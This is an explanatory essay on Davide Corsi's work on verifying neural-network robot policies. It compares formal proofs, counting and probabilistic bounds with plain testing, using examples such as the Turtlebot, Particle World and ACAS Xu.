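# Davide Corsi's views on guaranteeing the safety of learned agents

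## Who is Davide Corsi, and what does he want to guarantee?

Davide Corsi is a computer scientist who works on deep reinforcement learning for robots, in which a neural network learns to act by trial and error, and on formal verification, proving that such a network obeys a stated rule. According to his *Resume*, he spent a year at the University of Verona working on robots that monitor water quality, then did his doctorate there under Alessandro Farinelli from October 2019 to May 2023. In the first half of 2022 he visited Guy Katz at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Katz was the lead author of a 2017 paper that drew attention to research on neural-network verification, and Corsi writes in a later CV that he learned more about the subject there with the idea of combining it with his robotics work. He moved to the University of California, Irvine, in early 2024 to work with Roy Fox. His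 home page, where the latest news item is from July 2025, lists him as a postdoctoral researcher, and *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) still lists him at Irvine.

Nearly all of Corsi's papers are joint work, so the fullest statement of his own position is his doctoral thesis, *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, 2023). It starts from the complaint that learned agents are unpredictable, which is often dangerous around people or expensive hardware. In the talk *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi (2025) described surgery and navigation as settings where "even a single error is often unacceptable". He wants safety guaranteed before the robot starts work.

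His claims concern robots and similar controllers whose safety rule can be written as a condition on the network's inputs and outputs. They do not extend to the general risks of advanced AI. He mentions Isaac Asimov's robot stories in the thesis but says today's systems are far from them.

### A robot that steers by distances

The main test case in the thesis is the Turtlebot, a small wheeled research robot that has to reach a target without a map. At each step, a neural network receives nine numbers: seven distances from a lidar (a laser rangefinder), the angle to the target and the distance to the target. The network gives a score to each of three actions, moving forward, turning left and turning right, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. A trained network that maps what an agent senses to an action is called a policy.

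Corsi trains the policy with deep reinforcement learning (DRL). The network begins with random settings, and the robot drives around in a simulator, which returns a number, the reward, after every step. The reward is 1 for reaching the target and -1 for a collision. For any other step, it is three times how much closer the robot got to the target, minus 0.001 to discourage delay. The training algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions that led to a high total reward become more likely.

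A crash lowers that sum but isn't forbidden, so a policy that crashes now and then can still score well. Corsi doesn't object to this kind of scoring in chess, where winning is the only goal and strange strategies are welcome, and he says his arguments are weaker there. He contrasts chess with a plane full of passengers that has a critical failure, where landing quickly matters more than reaching the destination.

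The network consists of layers of units that do simple arithmetic. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The Turtlebot's network has two layers of 16 such units and just under 500 adjustable numbers in total.

An even smaller policy, with invented weights, shows what can go wrong. Its score for turning right is ReLU(20x − 1), where x is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle on the right, and its score for turning left is always 0.3. When the obstacle is half a metre away, the right score is 9 and the robot turns right. When the obstacle is 3 centimetres away, 20x − 1 is −0.4, ReLU makes it zero, and the robot turns left. So far, the policy's choices look sensible.

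### From a rule to SAT or UNSAT

One of the rules that Corsi works through is this: if an obstacle is close on the right and the other directions are clear, always turn left. "Close" needs a number. He takes 0.07 m, supposedly measured as the smallest distance at which a robot moving at full speed can still avoid a collision by turning the other way. Let x₀ be the distance on the right, x₁ the distance on the left, and x₂ and x₃ the distances in the two remaining directions, on a scale where 1 stands for a metre or more. Let y₀ be the score for turning right and y₁ the score for turning left. The rule becomes:

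if x₀ ∈ [0, 0.07] and x₁, x₂, x₃ ∈ (0.07, 1], then y₀ < y₁.

This is a safety property: for every input in a given set, the output must meet a given condition. To check it, a verifier needs a query with three parts. The first is the network N. The second is a precondition P, which picks out the inputs of interest, here the ranges of the four distances. The third is a postcondition Q, and it describes the output that nobody wants, here y₀ ≥ y₁. The verifier then searches for an input x that makes both conditions true:

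∃x : P(x) ∧ Q(N(x)).

If an input in the set violates the property, the verifier returns SAT, short for satisfiable, with that input as a counterexample. If no such input exists, it returns UNSAT, and the property holds for every input in the set, including those nobody has tested. SAT is therefore the undesirable result. The terms are easy to mix up, and Corsi swaps them in a few passages of his thesis, but the meanings given here are standard, and Corsi and colleagues use the same form of query in 2026.

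The invented policy fails. Its single ReLU gives the verifier two cases to consider. Below 0.05 m the right score is zero, less than the left score of 0.3, so the robot turns left as it should. From 0.05 m upwards the right score is 20x₀ − 1, which reaches 0.3 at 0.065 m, inside the forbidden range. The answer is therefore SAT. One counterexample is x₀ = 0.07, where the right score is 0.4 and the robot turns into the obstacle. Tests at 0, 2, 4 and 6 centimetres would have missed this failure. Raising the left score from 0.3 to 0.5 fixes the policy. The right score cannot exceed 0.4 anywhere in the range, so the answer is UNSAT, which proves that the repaired policy always turns left there. In a real network, each ReLU can double the number of cases to consider.

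A verifier is sound if it never calls an unsafe network safe, and complete if it always reaches a correct answer given enough time. Safety requires soundness, but completeness is sometimes worth giving up, as Corsi does when he moves from verifying single decisions to verifying sequences of them.

He needs to check sequences of decisions because the 0.07 m rule covers only one, and a robot can make a series of individually harmless turns and end up going in circles. He chains together several copies of the network, one per time step, and adds constraints that tie the action at one step to the inputs at the next. He can then check whether the robot ever reaches a bad state within that number of steps, or whether it can enter a loop that never passes through a good one. Real robots move along curves, but the solvers he uses accept only linear or piecewise linear constraints, so he replaces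 the true motion with a looser linear description that allows every real movement and some impossible ones. An UNSAT answer is still a proof, because the description includes everything the robot can do, but a SAT answer might be a false alarm that somebody has to check. He accepts the false alarms because he considers wrongly reporting a robot as safe to be the dangerous mistake.

### A licence before driving

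In his thesis, Corsi argues for training the agent under constraints, verifying many candidates, and deploying only those that pass. He compares this to how a learner driver has a teacher and then needs a licence before driving alone, and how a doctor needs a degree before operating. A learned agent should likewise get guidance while it trains and a certificate before it is deployed.

The comparison is good up to a point. A driving examiner sees a short sample of someone's driving but can fail them for anything, including faults that no one thought to put on the form. A formal certificate covers every input in its set, but only for the rules that someone wrote down. For those rules, it is a much stronger guarantee than a licence.

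Corsi distinguishes soft constraints from hard ones, and the rest of his programme depends on this distinction. An agent may sometimes break a soft constraint when doing so helps. For example, a racing driver should normally follow the ideal line but may leave it to overtake or because of rain. Driving straight into an obstacle is never acceptable, so the rule against it is a hard constraint. For the Turtlebot, the soft constraints discourage turning back and forth on the spot, turning more than 180 degrees one way when a shorter turn the other way would do, and turning at all when the target lies straight ahead and the path is clear. Avoiding collisions is a hard constraint. Training deals with the soft constraints, and the verifier then checks the hard ones.

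The obvious way to teach a soft constraint is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the agent breaks it. The trouble is the size of the penalty. When Corsi tried this in simulation, a penalty of 0.1 left the robot breaking the rules, while a penalty of 1.5 spoiled its performance on the task. The method he prefers, which he developed with Yerushalmi, Amir, Farinelli, Harel and Katz, sets a limit on violations and lets the algorithm find the penalty. Write J_R(π) for the expected reward of a policy π, J_C(π) for how often it breaks the rule on average, and h for the frequency that the designer will tolerate. Training then looks for

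max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − h).

The number λ is the penalty. While the policy breaks the rule more often than h, the algorithm raises λ, so avoiding violations counts for more in training. Once the frequency falls below h, λ shrinks towards zero and training again focuses mainly on the reward.

### Why training cannot finish the job

Corsi argues that putting the hard constraints into the same formula and setting h to zero would not replace the verifier, because DRL is numerical optimisation. An exact solution to the constrained problem would respect the constraints by definition. But the algorithm improves the network in small steps and ends up near some local optimum, so the resulting policy only approximates the best one and is not guaranteed to respect them.

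Another reason is that J_C is an average over the episodes that the policy happens to drive. A policy that breaks a rule once in ten million steps satisfies any threshold a designer is likely to set. Setting h = 0 doesn't help much, because the algorithm estimates the average from a finite number of simulated episodes, and a fault that never occurs in them doesn't affect the estimate.

Corsi tested an improved version of the method, without the hand-written rules, on three standard simulated tasks, each with a limit on violations. It got below the limit on two tasks but not on the third, in which a car has to reach a target. He lists the lack of any formal guarantee among the method's limitations. Training can be controlled more strictly, for instance with a shield that overrides unsafe actions, but he points to earlier studies in which limiting what an agent may try produced worse policies,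 or policies so cautious that the agent tended to do nothing.

He concludes that zero violations from training is "practically impossible", which is a little stronger than the argument supports. The argument shows only that training cannot *ensure* zero violations. Some trained networks may well have none, and the programme depends on this, because a verifier can only pick out safe networks if some exist.

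That is why Corsi trains so many networks. For the Turtlebot he kept 780, all of which reached the target without a collision in at least 96 per cent of training episodes. They came from three training algorithms, with 52 random starting points for each and five networks saved from every run. The verifier checks each candidate against the hard constraints and discards those that fail. Ordinary testing then picks the best-behaved of the rest. He expects that among many networks that show no violations in tests, at least one will probably pass the proof, though he offers no theorem for this. If every candidate fails, little harm is done, because nothing gets deployed. Trying hundreds of candidates also doesn't weaken a proof, whereas it makes the network with the best test score more likely to have been merely lucky.

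Corsi considered using the verifier during training. It could determine when to stop, but training would have to pause for every check. He could also add its counterexamples to the training data, but some algorithms can learn only from the current policy's own experience, and with the others the policy isn't guaranteed to improve. Using the verifier to select a policy after training avoids both problems.

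Corsi concedes that when a rule covers a very large set of inputs, finding a network that obeys it on all of them is often unlikely. For those cases he also measures the violation rate, the share of the input set on which a network breaks the rule.

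## Why does he think testing is not enough?

Verifying hundreds of candidate policies is slow, and sometimes none of them passes, so it is worthwhile only if faster tests cannot establish safety. A test here means letting the policy drive, usually in a simulator, and counting how often it succeeds or crashes. Corsi accepts that tests can expose a bad policy, but he denies that passing them shows a policy is safe.

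Corsi argues that tests can try only finitely many inputs, while a lidar, which measures distance on a continuous scale, has infinitely many possible inputs. Testing ten values for each of the Turtlebot's nine inputs would already take a billion combinations and still leave gaps. Engineers can often accept such gaps because they expect a system to treat similar inputs similarly, but in a neural network a tiny change in the input can switch the output to a different action. An input with this effect is called an adversarial input, though Corsi points out that ordinary sensor noise can produce one without an attack.

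Corsi also claims that the failures occur in states the robot rarely visits. The usual scores, total reward and success rate, reflect only the situations that came up during the test runs, so they miss these failures. The gaps would matter less if test runs reached all parts of the input set equally often, because a long series of tests would then find any fault of noticeable size.

How much a rare failure matters depends on the job. A policy that crashes in one run out of 500 may be fine for a toy, but a fleet using it for 10,000 runs a day would average 20 crashes a day. In surgery, even one crash may be unacceptable.

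### Failures in rarely visited states

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrated the point with CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They plotted the states the agent visited in 10,000 episodes beside the inputs on which the network violated a safety property. They found those inputs with ProVe, a tool that splits the input set into pieces and checks each one. Because the violations lay in areas the agent had rarely entered, Corsi and his colleagues concluded that testing would most probably miss them.

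This evidence consists of two plots, with no numbers for how often the agent reached the bad areas. It could also be read as support for testing, because if 10,000 episodes almost never lead to the bad inputs, a cart that keeps working under the same conditions will almost never encounter them either. The plots count against testing only if conditions might change, or if "almost never" isn't good enough.

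The evidence against reward as a measure of safety is firmer. Corsi and colleagues picked six networks that had all earned the maximum reward on an aircraft collision-avoidance task, and compared their decisions with the correct ones in a dataset of dangerous encounters. The networks' estimated collision rates ranged from 0.72 to 14.21 per cent, a roughly twentyfold difference. But running the networks on that dataset is also a test, and it exposed the difference, so the result is much weaker evidence against testing policies than against judging them by their reward.

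### Clean records and failed proofs

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) compare testing with verification more directly in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained more than 250 agents on Particle World, a small two-dimensional arena in which an agent with four distance sensors has to reach a target. The safety rule was that an agent moving towards an obstacle must never step further than the distance to it. The five best agents succeeded in 91 to 97 per cent of runs, and none of them collided in 100 random trials. Yet the verifier returned SAT for all five, meaning that each could break the rule on some input. The researchers also report that none of the hundreds of agents they analysed was safe on the whole input set. This counts against the hope in Corsi's thesis that a large enough pool would probably contain a safe network.

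A SAT answer after 100 clean trials shouldn't surprise anyone, though. A standard calculation, which the paper does not include, shows why. If a policy fails in a fraction p of independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure in 100 of them is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰,

which is still 5 per cent when p is about 0.03. At 95 per cent confidence, then, a clean record of this length leaves room for a failure rate of about 3 per cent. Bringing that limit down to 0.2 per cent takes about 1,500 clean trials.

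The same five agents did collide later, when Corsi and colleagues ran them without a shield to override unsafe actions. Collision rates were between 0.21 and 0.62 per cent, but they don't state whether these are percentages of episodes or of single actions, or how many runs they made. If the figures refer to episodes, there was about a 16 per cent chance that all five agents would complete their 100 trials without a collision, so the two results are compatible. If they refer to actions, the chance is only about one in 10,000, even with just five actions per trial, so episodes are the likelier reading. Either way, the later collisions show that 100 trials are too few, but not that testing cannot work.

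Corsi, Amir and colleagues ran a longer series of tests in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their simpler task, Jumping World, is a grid with randomly placed obstacles. The agent must not move in a direction where its sensors detect an obstacle, and it knows its own position only to within half a cell. They tested each of 25 networks from five training runs for 500 episodes, or about 120,000 actions. None of the networks collided, but ProVe found inputs that would cause a collision for the networks from every training run.

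Their "adversarial rate" is the same measure as the violation rate, but they also compute it region by region to map where the bad inputs lie. It was between 0.05 and 0.09 per cent for the five training runs.

These numbers support the claim about rarely visited states better than the CartPole pictures do. If just a tenth of a network's 120,000 actions had been responses to inputs drawn at random from the input set, an adversarial rate of 0.05 per cent would have led to about six collisions on average, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 0.25 per cent. The agents must therefore have met the bad inputs much less often than the size of the bad regions suggests.

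Jumping World is an artificial case, however. Its agent moves between discrete cells, and the researchers added the noise to make the inputs continuous, a step they call "somewhat artificial". They write that adversarial inputs would be much less likely to occur without it. They also say they kept only networks with a success rate of at least 95 per cent, but four of the five training runs they report fall slightly below that.

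On the maps, the bad regions were in different places for networks that differed only in their random starting values, and they moved between versions saved 20 episodes apart in a single training run. A clean test record for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next. Enlarging the networks from two hidden layers of 32 units to six layers of 256 also raised the average adversarial rate, from 0.09 to 0.20 per cent in Jumping World and from 1.69 to 4.59 per cent in a robot navigation task.

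### The 780 Turtlebot policies

In the largest study, *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues checked six properties on each of the 780 Turtlebot policies that Corsi kept as candidates, for a total of 4,680 queries. Three properties concern a single step in which the robot drives forward despite an obstacle ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right. Another concerns whether the robot can get stuck turning left and right forever, and the last two concern whether it can spin on the spot, to the left or to the right. The robot turns 30 degrees at a time, so a full circle takes 12 steps.

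Of the 780 policies, 752 broke at least one of the collision properties. Only two passed all six checks.

The results depended on the training algorithm. DDQN learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. REINFORCE skips the estimates and makes actions more likely if they led to high rewards. PPO works similarly but limits how far each update can change the policy. Each algorithm produced 260 of the policies.

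| Algorithm | Policies that broke a collision property | Policies that could alternate left and right forever | Full-circle queries that returned SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 | 260 | 44.8% |
| REINFORCE | 256 | 145 | 30.7% |
| PPO | 236 | 214 | 12.4% |

The last column leaves out queries that the verifier did not finish. PPO did best overall and produced both of the policies that passed, though REINFORCE was better at avoiding the left-right loop. But more than 90 per cent of the PPO policies broke a collision property, so a better algorithm would not have removed the need for a check.

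The single-step queries usually took seconds, the left-right loops minutes and the full circles hours. Amir and colleagues stopped each query after 12 hours, and 9.6 per cent of all queries reached that limit. All of those were 12-step queries, so the verifier left nearly three in ten queries of that type unresolved, even though these networks are very small.

The study is weaker evidence against testing than the figure of 752 suggests, because a policy needed only a 96 per cent success rate to qualify. A robot that failed once in 25 runs could qualify, so this was not a serious safety test.

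The researchers also tried a smarter test, a gradient attack, which starts from some input and uses the network's gradients to move towards one that breaks the rule. In the single-step collision queries, the verifier found 2,126 violations and the attack found 1,421 of them, about two-thirds. Searching for failures on purpose is clearly worthwhile, but when the attack finds none, the tester cannot tell whether any exist.

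### Would the robot ever meet these inputs?

A SAT answer doesn't prove that the robot will ever receive the bad input. Amir and colleagues let the sensors in the clear directions take any value that leaves room to turn, reasoning that a robot without a map can run into any arrangement of obstacles. This is reasonable for a single step, because someone could put posts around a Turtlebot to produce almost any set of seven distances, but it doesn't show how often a real building would produce them. Their experiments on a physical robot confirmed that policies the verifier had rejected were flawed, so the violations aren't just a product of the mathematics.

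Corsi and colleagues tested the connection in simulation, using a robot navigation task with 15 lidar readings. Their five policies collided in 1 to 2 per cent of ordinary runs, but in 17 to 23 per cent when the robot started near inputs that the verifier had flagged for its own policy. To check whether those starting points were simply difficult, they also started the other four policies near the inputs flagged for the first. These collided in only 1 to 3 per cent of runs, so the fault lay in the particular network rather than the starting point. Policies from a different training algorithm, TD3, showed the same jump, to between 12 and 34 per cent.

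So the flagged inputs do lead to crashes, at least in a simulator. But the researchers put the robot in those situations, and the experiment doesn't measure how often it would reach them by itself. Any crashes that happen when it does are already counted in the ordinary collision rate of 1 to 2 per cent. That rate is high enough for plain testing to rule these robots out of any safety-critical job. In Jumping World, where plain testing found nothing, starting near the bad inputs raised the collision rate only to about 1 or 2 per cent.

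In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), who had no part in Corsi's work, trained a dozen networks to steer a small racing car by lidar, verified them and then drove the real car. They found a strong correlation between verification results and safe behaviour in settings similar to the one they had modelled. This supports taking verification results seriously, but only where the model resembles the real surroundings.

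### The case for many more tests

Someone who favours testing could answer all of this by running millions of trials. If three million independent trials produced no failures, the failure rate would be below one in a million at 95 per cent confidence. That limit would hold for a network of any size and even for an infinite number of possible inputs, because it depends only on the number of independent trials, just as an opinion poll doesn't need a larger sample for a larger country.

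Such tests also measure how often the robot crashes over whole runs, which is what an operator wants to know. They can catch failures that no written rule covers. Corsi and colleagues themselves give the example of an obstacle between two lidar beams, which a robot can hit while obeying every rule about its sensor readings.

None of these papers discusses testing on that scale, but the work of Corsi and his co-authors suggests a reply. The statistical limit holds only for the conditions that the testers sampled. If the robot moves to a building with a different layout, or if its sensor degrades, states that were rare in the tests may become common. An UNSAT answer does not depend on how often each input occurs. Corsi and colleagues also object that training methods with guarantees "only in expectation" overlook inputs that an adversary might choose, and this objection applies to random tests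 too. Finally, no number of clean trials reduces the limit to zero.

The reply is convincing where conditions may change or someone may want the robot to fail, but it is weaker for a robot that does the same work in the same place for years. For such a robot, a failure rate below one in a million may matter less than the dangers the written rules don't cover.

It also assumes that the verifier will return UNSAT. In these studies, it rarely did so for every rule. A SAT answer gives a developer little information because, as Corsi and colleagues observe, it does not distinguish a policy that breaks the rule almost everywhere from one that breaks it only in extremely rare cases.

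## What do counting and probabilistic bounds offer instead of exact proof?

Counting the violating inputs shows a developer how much of the input set breaks the rule, while a SAT result shows only that at least one input does. The invented policy that scores a right turn at ReLU(20x − 1) and a left turn at 0.3 breaks its rule when the obstacle on the right is between 6.5 and 7 centimetres away. That half-centimetre is about 7 per cent of the 7-centimetre input range. A policy that always turned right would also produce a SAT result, but it would break the rule across the whole range.

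Corsi and colleagues proposed this percentage, the violation rate, as a safety score in 2021. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), Marzari, Corsi and colleagues define it for a network N, a precondition P and an unwanted output Q as

violation rate = |{x : P(x) ∧ Q(N(x))}| / |{x : P(x)}|.

The numerator counts the inputs that break the rule, and the denominator counts all the inputs the rule covers. For continuous inputs, volumes replace the counts. Corsi and his coauthors call the problem of computing the numerator #DNN-Verification. A developer can use the result to rank networks that have all failed the yes/no check. If no network passes completely, Corsi suggests in his thesis looking for one that is safe "with a given probabilistic tolerance".

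### Counting by splitting

ProVe, the tool from 2021, passes the range of every input through the network to get a range for every output. If the highest possible right score is below the lowest possible left score, the policy never turns right in the set. If the right score is always higher, the policy breaks the rule everywhere in the set. If the two ranges overlap, ProVe cuts the set in half and repeats the check on each half.

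For the invented policy, the right score ranges from 0 to 0.4 and the left score is 0.3, so the first attempt is inconclusive. Cutting the range at 3.5 centimetres shows that the rule holds in the lower half, where the right score is always 0. After three more cuts, each through the part still undecided, the rule holds on 87.5 per cent of the range and fails on 6.25 per cent, and the remaining 6.25 per cent is undecided. The violation rate is therefore between 6.25 and 12.5 per cent, and more cuts would narrow these bounds towards the true rate of 7.1 per cent.

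ProVe stops cutting the input space into smaller pieces at a chosen precision. Corsi and colleagues used the lidar's precision for a navigation robot. The pieces don't depend on each other, so a graphics card can check many at once. ProVe took 1,163 seconds on the 15 standard rules of an aircraft benchmark, compared with 25,527 seconds for an earlier verifier, Neurify, although Neurify was faster on four of the easier rules.

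The exact counter of 2023 also splits the input set, but it uses an ordinary verifier to run two queries on each piece. The first searches for an input that breaks the rule, and the second for an input that obeys it. If the first query returns UNSAT, the piece contains no violations, and if the second returns UNSAT, every point in the piece is a violation. If both return SAT, the counter cuts the piece in half. Marzari and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and should never give a negative output. On a grid with steps of 0.01, 8,951 of the 101 × 101 = 10,201 points break the rule, a violation rate of 87.7 per cent.

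### Why exact counts do not scale

Even deciding whether a network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample checks it quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting counterexamples is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

Their proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause needs at least one of three conditions to be true. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes

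1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 when at least one condition is true and 0 when none is. The network then adds up the results for all clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses only if the whole formula is true. With that total as the unwanted output, every solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one violating input. A fast way to count violations would therefore also be a fast way to count solutions, which is a known #P-complete problem.

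The work can grow quickly with the number of inputs. With 101 values per input, the grid has 101ⁿ points for n inputs, or about 10.5 billion for five inputs and about 10¹⁸ for the Turtlebot's nine. Splitting can settle large blocks at once, but where safe and unsafe inputs are closely mixed, it may have to continue down to single points, calling the verifier at each step.

### CountingProVe: an estimate with a stated confidence

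CountingProVe avoids most of this work by counting exactly in only a small part of the input set:

1. Draw random inputs from the current region and keep the ones that break the rule.
2. Cut the region at the median of these violating inputs along one dimension, so that about half of the violations lie on each side.
3. Toss a fair coin to choose a side, and discard the other.
4. After s cuts, count the violations in the remaining region exactly and divide by the size of the whole input set.
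5. Multiply the result by 2ˢ, since each cut removed about half of the violations, and by 2^(−β), which lowers the estimate a little for safety.
6. Repeat all of this t times and keep the lowest estimate.

The result is probably no higher than the true violation rate V, even if the cuts are badly placed. A violating input survives only if all s coin tosses go its way, and the probability of that is 2^(−s) wherever the cuts fall. On average, then, the last region contains a fraction 2^(−s) of all violations, and the scaled estimate E has a mean of 2^(−β)V. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds a given level with a probability of at most its mean divided by that level. So

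Pr(E > V) ≤ 2^(−β)V / V = 2^(−β).

The lowest of t independent estimates is too high only if all t are too high, and the probability of that is at most 2^(−βt). The lower bound is therefore correct with probability at least 1 − 2^(−βt). Marzari and colleagues use β = 0.02 and t = 350, which gives 1 − 2^(−7), or 99.2 per cent.

For an upper bound, they run the same procedure on the inputs that obey the rule and subtract the result from 100 per cent. They give the whole interval the same 99.2 per cent confidence as each end, which is slightly too high. Each end can be wrong with a probability of up to 0.78 per cent, so the proof guarantees only about 98.4 per cent for both together, just short of the 99 per cent they report. Raising t from 350 to 383 would bring the guarantee up to 99 per cent.

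A larger β needs fewer repetitions but gives a much wider interval. For a network with a true violation rate of 55.2 per cent, β = 1.5 and five repetitions gave an interval from 19 to 84 per cent in 32 seconds. The usual settings took 34 minutes and gave 54.1 to 57.5 per cent.

| Network | Inputs | Exact count | CountingProVe interval | CountingProVe time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 20.78%, in 234 minutes | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 minutes |
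| Small test network | 5 | unfinished after 24 hours | 48.59% to 52.22% | 124 minutes |
| Small test network | 10 | unfinished after 24 hours | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 minutes |
| ACAS Xu 2_1 | 5 | unfinished after 24 hours | 0.45% to 5.01% | 246 minutes |
| ACAS Xu 2_7 | 5 | unfinished after 24 hours | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 minutes |

The test networks have two hidden layers of 32 units. ACAS Xu is a benchmark of 45 larger networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The rule here is that "clear of conflict", the advice to do nothing, must not get the highest score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

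CountingProVe clearly beats exact counting, but it does worst at violation rates near zero, where safety matters most. Network 3_3 obeys the rule on every input, and an ordinary verifier proved this in 74 seconds. CountingProVe took about four hours and could only place the violation rate between 0 and 2.54 per cent. Its upper bound is loose because it comes from a deliberately low estimate of the share of inputs that are safe. When every input is safe, the factor 2^(−0.02) alone lowers that estimate by 1.4 percentage points.

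Plain random sampling is also a strong alternative to CountingProVe, which is hard to recommend to someone who wants only the violation rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 12,000 random inputs are enough to estimate that rate to within 1.5 percentage points at 99 per cent confidence. CountingProVe draws at least 1.5 million just to choose where to cut. In a later paper, Marzari, Corsi and others sampled a million inputs per network for comparison, which took about half a second.

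### ε-ProVe: a map of the safe regions

A percentage doesn't show a developer where the violations are. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) therefore addresses the problem of listing all the safe regions, called AllDNN-Verification. This is at least as hard as counting, because an exact list would also give the exact count. The paper's algorithm, ε-ProVe, produces an approximate list.

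ε-ProVe first combines the network's outputs into a single number that is negative when the network breaks the rule. It then draws n random inputs from a region. If none of them gives a negative number, it labels the region safe, and if all of them do, it labels the region unsafe. Otherwise it splits the region and repeats this on both parts, down to a minimum size. If a part still gives mixed results at that size, ε-ProVe doesn't label it safe.

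The confidence comes from a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942. Suppose that less than a fraction R of a region is safe. The chance that n independent random inputs are all safe is then less than Rⁿ. So if all n turn out safe, the claim that at least a fraction R of the region is safe has confidence

α = 1 − Rⁿ.

For R = 99.5 per cent and α = 99.9 per cent, n must be at least ln(0.001) / ln(0.995), which comes to 1,379 samples. This number doesn't depend on the network's size or number of inputs.

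A list of many regions needs more samples per region, because each region adds a chance of error. For all m regions to be right with confidence α, each needs a confidence of α^(1/m). With 10,000 regions, n rises to about 3,200, little more than twice the number needed for a single region. Marzari and colleagues use 3,500.

In their theorem, m counts only the regions that ε-ProVe returns, but it should count every region tested, since any of them could have passed by luck. The difference is small here. With 3,500 samples, the 99.9 per cent confidence holds for up to about 41,000 tested regions. Even if ε-ProVe tested all of the roughly 520,000 regions that 18 rounds of splitting can produce, the confidence would be about 98.7 per cent.

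The theorem also guarantees that ε-ProVe finds a certain share of the safe inputs, but this guarantee weakens as the number of network inputs grows. If the safe area consists of boxes at least 20 times as wide as the minimum size in every direction, the guaranteed share is 0.9 to the power of the number of inputs, which is 81 per cent for two inputs and 10 per cent for 22.

In experiments, ε-ProVe did much better than this. For a two-input network, it took 0.4 seconds to find 335 safe regions covering 78.5 per cent of the input set. An exact count took 234 minutes and gave 79.1 per cent. For a robot navigation network with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe covered 64.7 per cent in about a minute, compared with an estimate of about 67.6 per cent from a million random samples. Each ACAS Xu network took less than half a minute.

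Marzari and colleagues also ran ProVe on each of the 252 regions that ε-ProVe had labelled safe for one small network. ProVe found no violations in 250 of them and violation rates of 0.03 and 0.05 per cent in the other two. Regions labelled safe can therefore contain some violations, though both rates are well within the permitted 0.5 per cent.

In a later paper without Corsi, *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025), Marzari, Bicego and colleagues point out that ε-ProVe can break the input set into so many small regions that the list is hard to use or fills the computer's memory. Their replacement, RF-ProVe, uses many randomly built decision trees to propose larger boxes, then checks each box with the same sampling rule.

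### How is this different from testing?

ε-ProVe is itself a way of testing by random samples, so Corsi's objection that tests try only finitely many inputs applies to it too. If a network breaks a rule on 0.05 per cent of the input set, as some of the Jumping World agents did, 3,500 random inputs miss every violation about one time in six. ε-ProVe would then label the entire set safe. That would not contradict its guarantee, which allows violations on up to 0.5 per cent of a region.

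The method differs from driving the robot around and counting crashes in three ways. It draws inputs evenly from the whole set the rule covers, so it also reaches states the robot rarely visits. Each sample needs only one pass through the network instead of a simulated run. It also returns a map that a developer can use to decide where to retrain the network or add a shield.

These are good reasons to prefer it to ordinary tests for finding faults, but they don't make it a proof. Corsi seems to agree, because in the last chapter of his thesis he suggests using approximate methods to steer training towards safer policies and says they are not meant to replace formal verification. A tolerance of 0.5 per cent is reasonable for steering training, but it does not satisfy a hard constraint such as never driving into an obstacle.

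Some of Corsi's former co-authors have since worked on training methods. In *News_2025* (2025), Enrico Marchesini describes ε-Retrain, which improves an agent by retraining it from unsafe states it visited during training. Marzari's *Publications* page does not list Corsi as a co-author on the ε-Retrain paper or on a 2025 paper that applies probabilistic enumeration to safe robot navigation.

### Does a low violation rate mean few failures?

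Corsi writes in his thesis, as he and his colleagues did in 2021, that the violation rate is an upper bound on the actual probability of failure. This is true only if the robot meets the violating inputs no more often than random sampling from the input set would produce them. The CartPole agent rarely met them, but nothing guarantees the same for other agents.

The invented policy is a counterexample. Its violation rate is about 7 per cent. If the robot's job is to follow a wall on its right at a distance of 6.8 centimetres, though, nearly all of its inputs lie in the violating part, and it turns towards the wall almost every time. In general, if p(x) is the probability density of the inputs that the robot meets within the set, the chance that a decision there breaks the rule is

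∫ p(x) dx, taken over the violating inputs.

This equals the violation rate when p is uniform, and otherwise it can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The risk of error also grows with the number of decisions. A robot with a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing wrongly at each independent decision has a 63 per cent chance of at least one error in 1,000 decisions.

The violation rate can still help compare networks. The best evidence comes from the six aircraft networks that had all earned the maximum reward. Corsi and colleagues measured how often each broke two simple rules: never turn left when another aircraft is close on the left, and never turn right when one is close on the right.

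| Violation rate | Estimated collision rate |
|---|---|
| about 50% | 14.21% |
| about 40% | 9.34% |
| about 30% | 8.22% |
| about 20% | 5.04% |
| about 10% | 3.71% |
| about 5% | 0.72% |

The networks rank in the same order in both columns. This supports using the violation rate to choose between networks, although there are only six, and Corsi and colleagues picked them from a larger pool so that their violation rates would be evenly spaced.

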